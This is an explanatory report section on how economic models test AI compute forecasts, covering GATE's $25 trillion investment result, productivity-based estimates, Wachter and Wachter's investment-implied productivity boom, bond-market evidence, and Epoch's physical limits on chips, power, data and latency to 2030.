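At the start, each dollar of hardware performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per year, a figure that Erdil and colleagues derive from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100. About 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Expanding the stock quickly costs extra, because chip factories take about two years to build and rely on specialised suppliers. GATE represents these adjustment costs with the formula

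cost of new compute = V × ((1 + ax)^χ − 1)/(χa)

V is what the existing stock would cost at the basic price, and x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of that stock. By default, a is 2 years and χ is 4. With these values, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the basic price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs 10 times. Under the milder formula for ordinary capital, adding 100% in a year costs only 1.5 times the basic price.

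Research makes both hardware and software more efficient, with diminishing returns:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ × (distance left to the ceiling)

E is the current efficiency, R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that matches the formula to recent progress. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only a tenth. The exponent φ makes each further gain harder. A tenfold improvement cuts later growth by about 16% for hardware, where φ is 0.077, and by about half for software, where φ is 0.32. The last factor is calculated from logarithms and falls from 1 to zero as efficiency approaches its ceiling. The ceiling for hardware is 100,000 times the starting efficiency. For software, Erdil and colleagues give 10,000 times in one place and 100,000 in another.

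In the model, hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70%. Epoch's more recent estimates are higher, at 49% a year for hardware and a tripling each year for algorithms, so optimism about technical progress does not explain the model's results.

Effective compute is the usable compute stock multiplied by software efficiency. Better software immediately improves every chip in use, while better hardware only affects new purchases. Usable compute cannot exceed a physical limit of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Erdil and colleagues calculate this limit from the best possible efficiency of current chip technology and 1% of the heat that the Earth gives off. The limit matters for the longest forecasts. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year from GATE's starting value of 10²⁸ FLOP per year, it would reach the limit around 2051. If the limit were instead at the low end of the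 range that Erdil and colleagues consider plausible, the stock would reach it around 2042.

### From compute to output

The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10% and stays there until effective training compute passes a threshold, C₀. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀)/(log T − log C₀)

T is the compute needed to automate every task. Its default, 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, comes from Cotra's estimate. C₀, the compute at which automation starts, is about six orders of magnitude lower, so each tenfold increase in compute automates roughly another 15% of tasks. Davidson introduced this distance in his 2023 model and called it the FLOP gap.

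AI can also take on harder tasks by computing for longer on each one. In the simulation's default settings, a system can use up to 100,000 times more compute at run time, which has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. This lowers the threshold to a training run of about 10²⁸ effective FLOP, 230 times larger than the largest run at the start of the simulation. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues extrapolate, training runs would reach this threshold in less than two and a half years.

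Once a task is automatable, the number of "digital workers" doing it equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one worker's output. That requirement rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP per year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. An H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP per year, so replacing one person on the hardest task takes about 30 of them. On the task 30% of the way up the scale, one H100 could replace about 60,000 people. The first newly automated tasks therefore take very little compute, which gives the planner a strong reason to automate them early.

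Output depends on ordinary capital K and a combined measure of labour, human and digital:

Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35, with N = (∫ Nᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Nᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ measures how easily one task can replace another. At the default of −0.65, tasks complement each other, so the ones that only people can do limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect.

Suppose automated tasks have unlimited digital workers, capital stays fixed, and people move to the remaining tasks. Raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% then multiplies output by about 1.5, and raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies output by 2.6. If the first increase takes two years, output grows by 23% a year. Output can therefore grow very fast long before AI can do every task, as long as the automated share rises quickly.

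The table shows the defaults for some of the most uncertain parameters and the ranges that users of the model can choose from.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to automate all tasks | 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Compute to replace a worker on the easiest task | 10¹⁵ FLOP per year | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
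| Adjustment cost exponent (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Compute stock limit | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year | 8.6 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ |

### The result: $25 trillion a year

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, under the default parameters. The model's starting value for actual spending on compute is $200 billion a year. Most of the benefit comes years later, so the planner diverts money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres before AI adds much to output.

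In the model, world output then grows 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated, and it passes 30% a year once AI can do 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, gives growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the historical 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the modeled world has enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

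This makes GATE an awkward test of a compute forecast. Economic checks usually suggest that a trend forecast's spending is too high, but against GATE it looks far too low. If the largest training run received 5% of the planner's $25 trillion, it would cost $1.25 trillion, more than twice what Cotra's path reaches by 2050. But Epoch AI called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". Epoch AI's user guide describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own predictions, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

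The dollar figure also exaggerates how far the trend falls below the model's result for compute, because the planner pays steep adjustment costs. Suppose the whole initial stock is the default for runtime compute, 10²⁸ FLOP per year, which would cost $10 billion at the basic price. Under the adjustment cost formula, spending $200 billion on hardware roughly doubles the stock in a year, after depreciation, while spending all $25 trillion multiplies it by about six. Spending 125 times as much therefore adds only about four times as much new compute that year, because costs rise with roughly the fourth power of the amount added.

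### Adding frictions

Erdil and colleagues also built optional versions of the model in which the planner behaves more like real investors. One adds an "R&D wedge" to account for knowledge that spreads to competitors. Companies do less research when they can't keep all of its benefits, so in this version the planner acts as if research were several times less effective than it is.

In another version, the planner doesn't know how far automation can go. For example, the planner may think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do them all. The two possibilities look identical until AI reaches 30%, so the planner has to invest before finding out which is true. In a third version, workers can't change tasks when AI takes over their work. In the simple case above, automating 30% of tasks then raises output 1.3-fold instead of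 1.5-fold.

Potlogea and Ho found that the R&D wedge alone hardly changed initial investment, probably because it affects only research, while much of the early money goes into hardware. Adding uncertainty reduced investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, still around $16 trillion. With all three frictions, economic growth was 12% a year, roughly the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, when AI could do 40% of tasks. It still passed 30% a year around full automation.

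These checks are weaker than they look because full automation turns out to be possible in every simulation, even when the planner doubts it. They show that explosive growth still occurs with a cautious planner and slow adjustment, but they don't test whether it would occur if AI could never do some of the work. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) says that further work would include calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting its equations to produce realistic predictions.

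### Why companies spend so much less

A planner's choice is a forecast of actual spending only under certain conditions. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, pointed out that, apart from the effects of research on others, the planner's solution would match the market's if markets were sufficiently complete. Because of those effects, companies may invest too little, since they ignore some benefits of their research, or too much, since they also ignore its dangers and may compete for a dominant position. Golub recommended that Epoch study how taxes, subsidies and similar distortions would change the path of investment.

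GATE also leaves out several obstacles that investors would expect. In the model, digital workers can do physical tasks without robots, training data never runs out, and no regulator keeps AI out of a profession. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may fear punitive taxes on unusually large profits, or may copy one another and assume that the future will resemble the past. Potlogea and Ho could not identify a main cause of the gap.

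Other critics doubt the equations that link compute to automation and output. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, and put the odds of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They said Epoch had little justification for the shape of the automation curve, which determines how much work each additional unit of compute replaces. They also objected to using a single number for how well any task can substitute for any other, from trimming hedges to driving a bus. As Fradkin noted, macroeconomists routinely make this assumption, but it matters more when the question is which tasks will hold back growth. Golub had a related concern. He expected AI's role to change as it improves, for instance from assisting experienced workers to supervising them, and thought letting ρ vary could overturn some of the model's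 qualitative results.

The cost of compute looks wrong too. In the calculation above, $200 billion of hardware spending buys only what $13 billion would buy at the basic price. Real buyers do not lose over 90% of their money, so either the starting stock is too small or the adjustment costs are too steep. Erdil and colleagues started from published estimates of roughly 10²⁹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year for the world's compute and reduced them by at least a factor of ten, because AI could not use all of that compute. Lower adjustment costs could let the planner buy the same compute for far less than $25 trillion.

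The remaining possibility is that the world really does invest too little. Potlogea and Ho note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would transfer much of that to the owners of AI. By a rough calculation, if full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and is 20 years away, bringing it forward by a year is worth about $19 trillion today at a discount rate of 5%, or about $7 trillion at 10%, which is closer to what private investors require. Any one company could expect to capture only a fraction of this, so individual firms could behave sensibly and still spend far less than the planner.

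Potlogea and Ho think the result should make people at least somewhat more inclined to believe that the world is underinvesting in AI, though they accept that possible harms from AI count against investing more. But the case for investing $25 trillion depends on the same assumptions that produce 23% growth two years later, so anyone who rejects the growth figure, as they do, has a reason to distrust the investment figure too. Ordinary growth in 2027 won't test the forecast, because the forecast assumed investment in 2025 that never happened.

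### Spending by rule in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model includes a similar loop from compute to automation and back to research and output. Erdil and colleagues took the FLOP gap and their estimate of the returns to hardware research from it. But Davidson set growth rates for the share of world output that goes to AI chips and the share of those chips used in training, rather than having a planner weigh consumption against investment. Both shares grow at moderate preset rates until AI can do enough of the economy's work to attract serious attention, then at faster ones until they reach their limits.

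The rule makes Davidson's path much smoother. With his original settings, spending on chips rises about 23% a year before the switch. Starting from $200 billion, spending would take nearly 24 years to reach the $25 trillion that GATE's planner spends immediately.

This is closer to how companies have behaved, since they tend to increase spending after seeing results. But Davidson chose the growth rates himself, so the model can't show whether that spending is worthwhile. Nothing in the model corrects the rates if they are wrong, which is why the 2025 re-run could replace them with observed ones. Automation can still raise spending by making the economy larger, so the model tests whether an assumed share of output is enough to pay for a given amount of compute, but it provides no independent support for that share.

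### What small productivity gains would justify

Task-based estimates of AI's benefits imply far less spending than GATE does. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take on by the average cost saving on each. For example, a 14% saving on 5% of the economy's work gives a gain of 0.7%. Potlogea and Ho cite his related estimate that AI would raise American GDP by less than 2% over the same period.

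These gains limit what AI hardware can earn. In a world economy of $110 trillion, 0.7% is about $770 billion a year. The earlier revenue test assumed that each dollar of investment has to bring in 26 cents a year. On that assumption, the gain would support only about $3 trillion of chips and data centres, even if the owners of the hardware received all of it. Replacing these every five years would cost $600 billion a year, less than the $755 billion that five American firms are expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. If spending stayed at $600 billion a year, compute would grow only if hardware became cheaper.

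That reading is generous in some respects, because the full gain arrives only after ten years and AI users would keep part of it. But if the 0.7% is what remains after users have paid for AI, the hardware could earn more. The GDP figure allows higher spending. If AI raised world output by 2%, the same calculation would support about $1.7 trillion a year, although part of the extra output would have to pay for other kinds of capital.

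GATE and the productivity estimate imply justified spending of $0.6 trillion to $25 trillion a year, a range of about 40-fold. Actual spending is near the bottom of that range. The two estimates differ mainly in how much work AI is assumed to do. Acemoglu considered what AI could do profitably within a decade, based on the much weaker systems of 2024, while GATE assumes that AI will eventually do all work.

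Revenue may soon show whether the lower estimate is too low. If the two leading laboratories' combined revenue keeps tripling every year from its current $105 billion, in less than two years customers will be paying them more than $770 billion a year, the entire worldwide gain implied by the 0.7% estimate. Some customers would be buying entertainment or experimenting at a loss, but it would be hard to argue that they expected only such a small productivity gain.

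### Growth models from 2026

More recent models treat compute spending in different ways, and none of them has settled how large it should be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI could speed up its own development without any more compute or researchers. They describe each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress in algorithms becomes self-sustaining if

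(effect of existing algorithms on new progress) + (effect of capability on new progress) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The first term is usually well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find, so the loop through AI capability has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They calculated that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they see signs that this figure is rising.

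If this is right, rapid progress still requires paying for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which higher output finances compute. This loop is weak while AI contributes little to the economy. For instance, if a 10% improvement in capability raised output by 1% and compute spending remained a fixed share of output, spending would also rise by only 1%. Investors can make spending grow faster by devoting a larger share of output to compute, as they have in recent years, but only until that share reaches its limit. The calibration provides a threshold for acceleration but no yearly path for compute spending to compare with a forecast.

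*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) does include such a path. It adds AI to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, and calculates the best share of output to invest in AI. The share first falls and later rises because AI has two effects. It speeds up research, which justifies high investment early on, but the returns shrink as ideas become harder to find. It also automates tasks, which gradually moves income from labour to capital and makes investment more attractive. Cotra's spending share follows almost the opposite path, climbing quickly until about 2042 and then staying constant.

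*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) starts instead from the supply of savings. It adds up the investment needed to maintain existing capital and automate more tasks, then tests whether people can finance it from income other than wages. Automation can finance itself only if each advance generates enough extra saving from this income to cover the higher cost of the next. That cost need not grow without limit as automation nears completion, since the remaining advances can become smaller. GATE lacks this financing condition because its planner can draw on all of the world's output from the first year without needing willing lenders.

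## What current investment implies about expected growth

Models such as GATE start from assumptions about technology and calculate how much people should invest. Economists can run the calculation in reverse, starting from what firms spend and working out how productive they must expect their new capital to be. This is a revealed-preference argument, which infers what people expect from what they do. Economists using it don't need to estimate which tasks AI will automate or how much compute each task takes, but they have to assume that firms try not to invest at a loss.

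Wachter and Wachter applied this method to their capex figures for the five large American firms, which total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

### From spending to a productivity boom

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector depends on productivity z and capital K:

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

Here α, capital's share of output, is 1/3. Productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps by a large factor, which Wachter and Wachter call a rare boom. A boom makes capital more productive but adds no chips or buildings, so firms suddenly want much more capital than they own.

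They keep investing until one more dollar of capital is expected to earn only what it costs to hold. Economists call the earnings the marginal product of capital and the cost its user cost, which is the required return r plus the depreciation rate δ. When no further boom is likely, the condition is

α × (z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

Wachter and Wachter set r at 15% and δ at 25%, so each dollar of AI capital must earn 40 cents a year. (The earlier revenue test needed only 26 cents, because it assumed a lower return and a longer life.) Solving for K gives the amount of capital firms want:

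K = z × (α/(r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

Desired capital is proportional to productivity. If r, the return investors require, is the same before and after the boom, the term containing it cancels when one divides the new level of desired capital by the old one. The growth in desired capital then equals the size of the boom, whatever the value of r. If r had fallen from 15% to 10%, cheaper capital would explain a factor of 1.2, leaving a smaller boom. Wachter and Wachter think r has risen, if anything.

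To measure the growth in desired capital, they assume that the $155 billion the firms spent in 2022 just replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the firms then owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of AI capital. A boom of size B raises the desired amount to $620 billion × B. Over four years, the firms must pay for the extra capital, one year of depreciation on the old stock and three years on the new one:

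2,452 = 620 × (B − 1) + 155 + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × B

This gives a B of 2.69, so the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. Capital grows to about $1,670 billion, and more than half of the $2,452 billion is spent on replacing equipment.

### The scenarios

For later years, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen. The two chances produce three scenarios:

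| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP | AI share of output | AI investment per year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The extra GDP comes on top of ordinary growth, and the AI sector starts at about 3% of output. Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data, and it is already well above Acemoglu's estimate of less than 2% over ten years. Even so, annual AI investment falls to less than half the 2027 estimate, because firms have finished catching up and only need to replace old equipment.

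The paper's abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, but its introduction puts the singularity scenario at about 40. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the difference, but their equations produce both figures at different dates. In their main investment paths, firms close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. In 2030, productivity has already jumped three times but capital is still catching up, and the equations give about 39 to 41 points. They give 58 points once capital has fully adjusted, several years later, so about 40 is the right figure for 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter puts the scenario at over 50 points "by the early 2030s", which fits this reading.

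In the model, a boom has a 4% chance of occurring each year after 2030. Wachter and Wachter derived this probability from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index were about 1% of share prices, and they assumed that investors require a real return of about 8%, so dividends must grow about 7% a year. A boom adds 169% to AI productivity, so a 4% annual chance gives expected growth of 6.8% a year. In the moderate scenario, the possibility of further booms raises the expected gain in GDP from AI to 30% by 2050, although 44% of the simulated paths have no further boom.

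The 4% is much less reliable than the 2.7 because it is based on attributing the whole stock market's expected dividend growth to AI and ignoring the cash that companies return through share buybacks. If buybacks brought total payouts to 3% of share prices, expected growth would be about 5% a year and the chance of a boom about 3%.

### How firm is the figure of 2.7?

The table shows how the estimated boom changes with the inputs. The last two rows apply Wachter and Wachter's formula to different spending totals.

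| Change | Size of boom |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Each firm calculated separately | 2.0 (Amazon) to 6.1 (Oracle) |
| Depreciation of 15% instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| Most of the catching up happens near 2027 | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| xAI and specialist data-centre firms included | 2.9 |
| No growth in capex from 2026 to 2027 | 2.4 |

The lower depreciation rate reflects the longer life of buildings and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter report that this rate reduces the estimated boom to 2.2, but they keep 2.7 when they recalculate the scenarios because they argue that a real change in productivity shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. This raises the extra GDP to between 7% and 72%. But they inferred the boom from a calculation that includes depreciation, so 2.2 is the consistent estimate at the lower rate. Readers can try other inputs in Wachter's *AI transition calculator*, a spreadsheet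 that accompanies the paper.

More seriously, the estimate depends on where the data end. With spending only up to 2025, the formula gives a boom of 1.4. Adding 2026 raises it to 2.0, and adding 2027 raises it to 2.7. The boom supposedly happened before 2024, so later spending shouldn't keep making it larger. The estimate keeps rising because the formula assumes firms catch up immediately, while their actual spending has accelerated every year. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the mismatch and note that adding standard adjustment costs wouldn't fix it, because a model with those costs also predicts that investment slows after a single boom.

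The 2027 figure is only an estimate, and it makes up 44% of the total. Wachter and Wachter add in their slides that some of the spending may be preparation for future booms, which would make the first one smaller. Capex is also an imperfect measure of the build-out because the big firms increasingly lease data centres instead of building them (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### Turning the result into a test of compute forecasts

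To test a compute forecast, one can divide the model's investment path by an assumed price of compute and compare the result with the trend. The example below compares purchases of AI computing capacity in 2031 with those in 2027. It makes three assumptions:

- investment in 2031 equals the amount in the last column of the scenario table
- chips take the same share of investment as in 2027
- the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, the recent rate measured by Epoch AI

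By 2031, a unit of compute costs about a fifth of its 2027 price. For comparison, Epoch's trend in total chip sales is 2.5-fold growth a year.

| Path | Spending in 2031 (2027 = 1) | Compute bought in 2031 (2027 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.4 | 2 |
| Transformative | 1.1 | 5 |
| Singularity | 2.9 | 14 |
| Trend | 7.9 | 39 |

To stay on the trend, the five firms would have to spend about $8.6 trillion in 2031, 2.7 times as much as in the singularity scenario. The trend forecast is therefore too optimistic in all three scenarios, by a factor of about 3 to 20. Spending in the singularity scenario would match the trend forecast only if the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.9 a year.

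Cotra's forecast does better on this test. She projects that training compute will grow about 12-fold in four years, which falls between the transformative and singularity scenarios if the largest run takes a constant share of purchases. The spending she projects for later years is harder to justify. If the replacement spending in the scenario table grows at the expected 6.8% a year until 2050, her $510 billion training run would equal nearly a third of the AI sector's annual replacement spending in the moderate scenario, about an eighth in the transformative one and under a twentieth in the singularity one.

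Wachter and Wachter tested one long-run forecast. Elon Musk has described eventually launching a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of AI computing capacity into space every year. If chips last four years, about four terawatts would be in operation at once. At the model's expected growth rate, the AI sector reaches this level in 2051 in the singularity scenario and in 2065 in the transformative one. Reaching it within a decade would require growth of more than 25% a year.

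These comparisons provide no evidence about the years before 2028, because the model takes spending in those years as given. They also depend on the assumed 50% chances, so they show which future booms a forecast requires but not whether those booms are likely.

### Bubbles and rivalry

The method measures what managers believe, so it cannot distinguish justified beliefs from a bubble. If the five firms doubled their spending out of enthusiasm alone, the formula would give a larger boom. When a listener on the Capitol Forum call asked whether the paper assumes that the investments are rational, Jessica Wachter agreed that this was "our a priori assumption". She defended it by pointing out that the largest American companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years. According to the paper, the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history without a boom.

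The usual precedent is the fibre-optic network of the late 1990s. Companies laid far more cable than customers then needed, though people eventually found uses for it. AI chips lose most of their value in about four years, so if demand rose late, companies could not recoup their investment.

So far, productivity statistics don't show the boom. In the model, a 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity adds almost 3% to GDP before firms install any new capital, or about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread over four years. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of American productivity that excludes gains from using existing workers and equipment more intensively. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. One year of such data is noisy, but it is hard to reconcile with a boom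 that has already happened. On the call, Wachter described the condition more loosely, saying the firms' productivity needs to have risen 2.7-fold by 2030.

Rivalry may also lead firms to overspend. If each firm expects to win most of the market, their combined investment can exceed what the market will support, even if each firm's decision looks sensible on its own. Wachter and Wachter's separate estimates for each firm only partly address this. They show that most of the firms need a large boom even if each expects to be the sole survivor, but at most one of the five can be right to expect that. The model also omits the possibility that firms expect a government rescue if their investments fail, which would make them willing to spend more.

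Other omissions could instead make the model's estimates too low. Firms that expect monopoly profits may hold back investment to keep prices high, in which case a given amount of spending would imply a larger boom. The model also ignores any benefit that cheaper AI brings to the rest of the economy, so its GDP figures are too low if the boom is real.

Spending can also be partly self-justifying. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, high valuations make funding cheaper and so increase AI investment. If optimism lasts long enough, the capital stock can pass a threshold beyond which the economy keeps accumulating capital even after investors lower their expectations. A compute forecast based on current spending could then turn out right even though investors' beliefs were wrong.

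### What bond markets expect

Interest rates provide a second test, based on the expectations of a much wider group of investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed it in an online essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Lenders who expect rapid growth demand a higher return, and so do lenders who expect AI to kill them. As an approximation,

real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

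The first two terms are the return that GATE's planner requires. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. They also found that countries that grow faster, or are expected to, tend to have higher real rates.

The test is better at detecting confident expectations of rapid growth than moderate probabilities of it. Suppose investors were certain that consumption would grow 20% a year instead of 2% for ten of the next 30 years. With GATE's η of 1.45, the 30-year real rate would be almost nine percentage points higher. The actual rate in May 2026 was 2.7%, so investors are not confident that such a boom will happen. But a 10% chance of the same boom would raise the rate by only about 0.3 points, because that chance reduces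 the value of a bond by at most 10%. Bond yields move by that much for many other reasons.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, heavy AI investment can coexist with moderate interest rates because growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, and this uncertainty makes people save more, which holds safe rates down. With their preferred degree of risk aversion, even the singularity scenario raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point. Faster growth would also make it easier for the US government to repay its debt, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in Treasury yields.

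*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields should have risen if each release had made rapid growth seem more likely. In the paper's simple model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or some combination. The test can't separate extinction from extreme abundance, since extra money would be worthless in either case. The revised version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reports that the movements were concentrated in longer-term bonds. PIMCO, a large bond investor, also notes in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that long-term yields have tended to fall around AI news.

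Fifteen events is a small sample, and the statistical test assumes that release dates are as good as random. Falling yields may also reflect optimism about government finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an online essay, estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If markets fully priced this in, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. This effect could hide a rise in expected growth, although Andrews and Farboodi found that corporate bond yields fell too.

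Critics have also questioned the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth mainly brought new goods, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, money might be worth more in the future and people would save more. The extinction argument is also doubtful, because people who think they will probably die in a catastrophe may still save in case they survive.

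By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason for rates to rise even more. In its model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Competition for that share pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If Maresca is right, today's rates are stronger evidence against an imminent transformation. But households in the model also accept lower returns from productive capital because owning it has strategic value. That would undermine Wachter and Wachter's method, since firms could invest heavily without expecting a matching gain in productivity.

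Long-term yields have risen in 2026. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI spending plans, though oil-driven inflation had also pushed yields up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers are still debating what AI means for interest rates. Kirchner, in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, thinks Halperin might consider the rise too small to imply transformative growth. He also cites Dallas Fed research on how AI investment adds to the interest-rate risk bondholders bear. The rise is hard to interpret because heavy borrowing to build data centres can push yields up whether or not the data centres prove worth their cost.

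## Checking forecasts against chips, power and construction times

Even if investors are willing to pay for more compute, it can arrive late, because someone has to make the chips, supply the electricity and put up the buildings. Analysts can test a compute forecast by converting it into a list of physical requirements and comparing that list with what suppliers could deliver. The conversion takes two formulas:

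chips = compute / (speed × utilisation × run length)

power = chips × watts per chip × overhead

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Overhead covers the electricity that servers, networks and cooling use beyond what the chips draw.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, shows how the formulas work. An H100 performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation over 72 days, the first formula gives about 16,000 chips, the number Meta used. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including the equipment around it, so the run needed 27 megawatts (MW).

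### Epoch's study of limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI used this kind of calculation in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. If compute grows fourfold each year from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, a training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Completing it in six months with faster 8-bit arithmetic would take about 16 million H100s. These would draw 27 gigawatts (GW), but Epoch expected newer chips to do four times as much computation per watt, and put the requirement at about 6 GW.

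Epoch then estimated how much of each input one developer could obtain by 2030, and the largest run that input would allow.

| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
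| Latency | a run of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate started from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, gives roughly 90 GW in 2030. If other computing grows 8% a year, it takes up 60 GW and leaves 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, or 8 GW. The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity. AI would have only 11 GW if total capacity grew 10% a year, and 59 GW if it grew 20%.

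Epoch found that two late stages of manufacturing limited chip output. One was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. The other was advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Silicon wafers were less scarce. Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the 5-nanometre capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, several times what the trend required.

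The data limit uses the earlier formula for training compute, six times parameters times tokens. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute use about 20 tokens per parameter, so:

compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could supply the rest, but Epoch's guesses for how many text tokens an image is worth ranged from 2 to 290. Because compute grows with the square of the data, this uncertainty gives the data limit the widest range in the table. Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI systems generate, although it thought such data could raise the limit substantially.

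Latency, the delay in passing signals between chips, limits the size of a training run however many chips it uses. A model learns from its data in batches, and each batch has to wait for the update from the previous one. If a developer linked data centres across the United States by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, each update would take at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, it could process 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays inside a data centre can matter more, because signals have to cross between chips at every layer of the model.

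The latency limit is far above the training compute projected for 2030, but it matters for longer forecasts. If training compute kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass the lower end of Epoch's range for the limit in 2032 and the upper end in 2034. Cotra's path crosses the same range between about 2039 and 2048. Developers could raise the limit with larger batches or different network layouts, but Epoch had little evidence on how much either would raise it.

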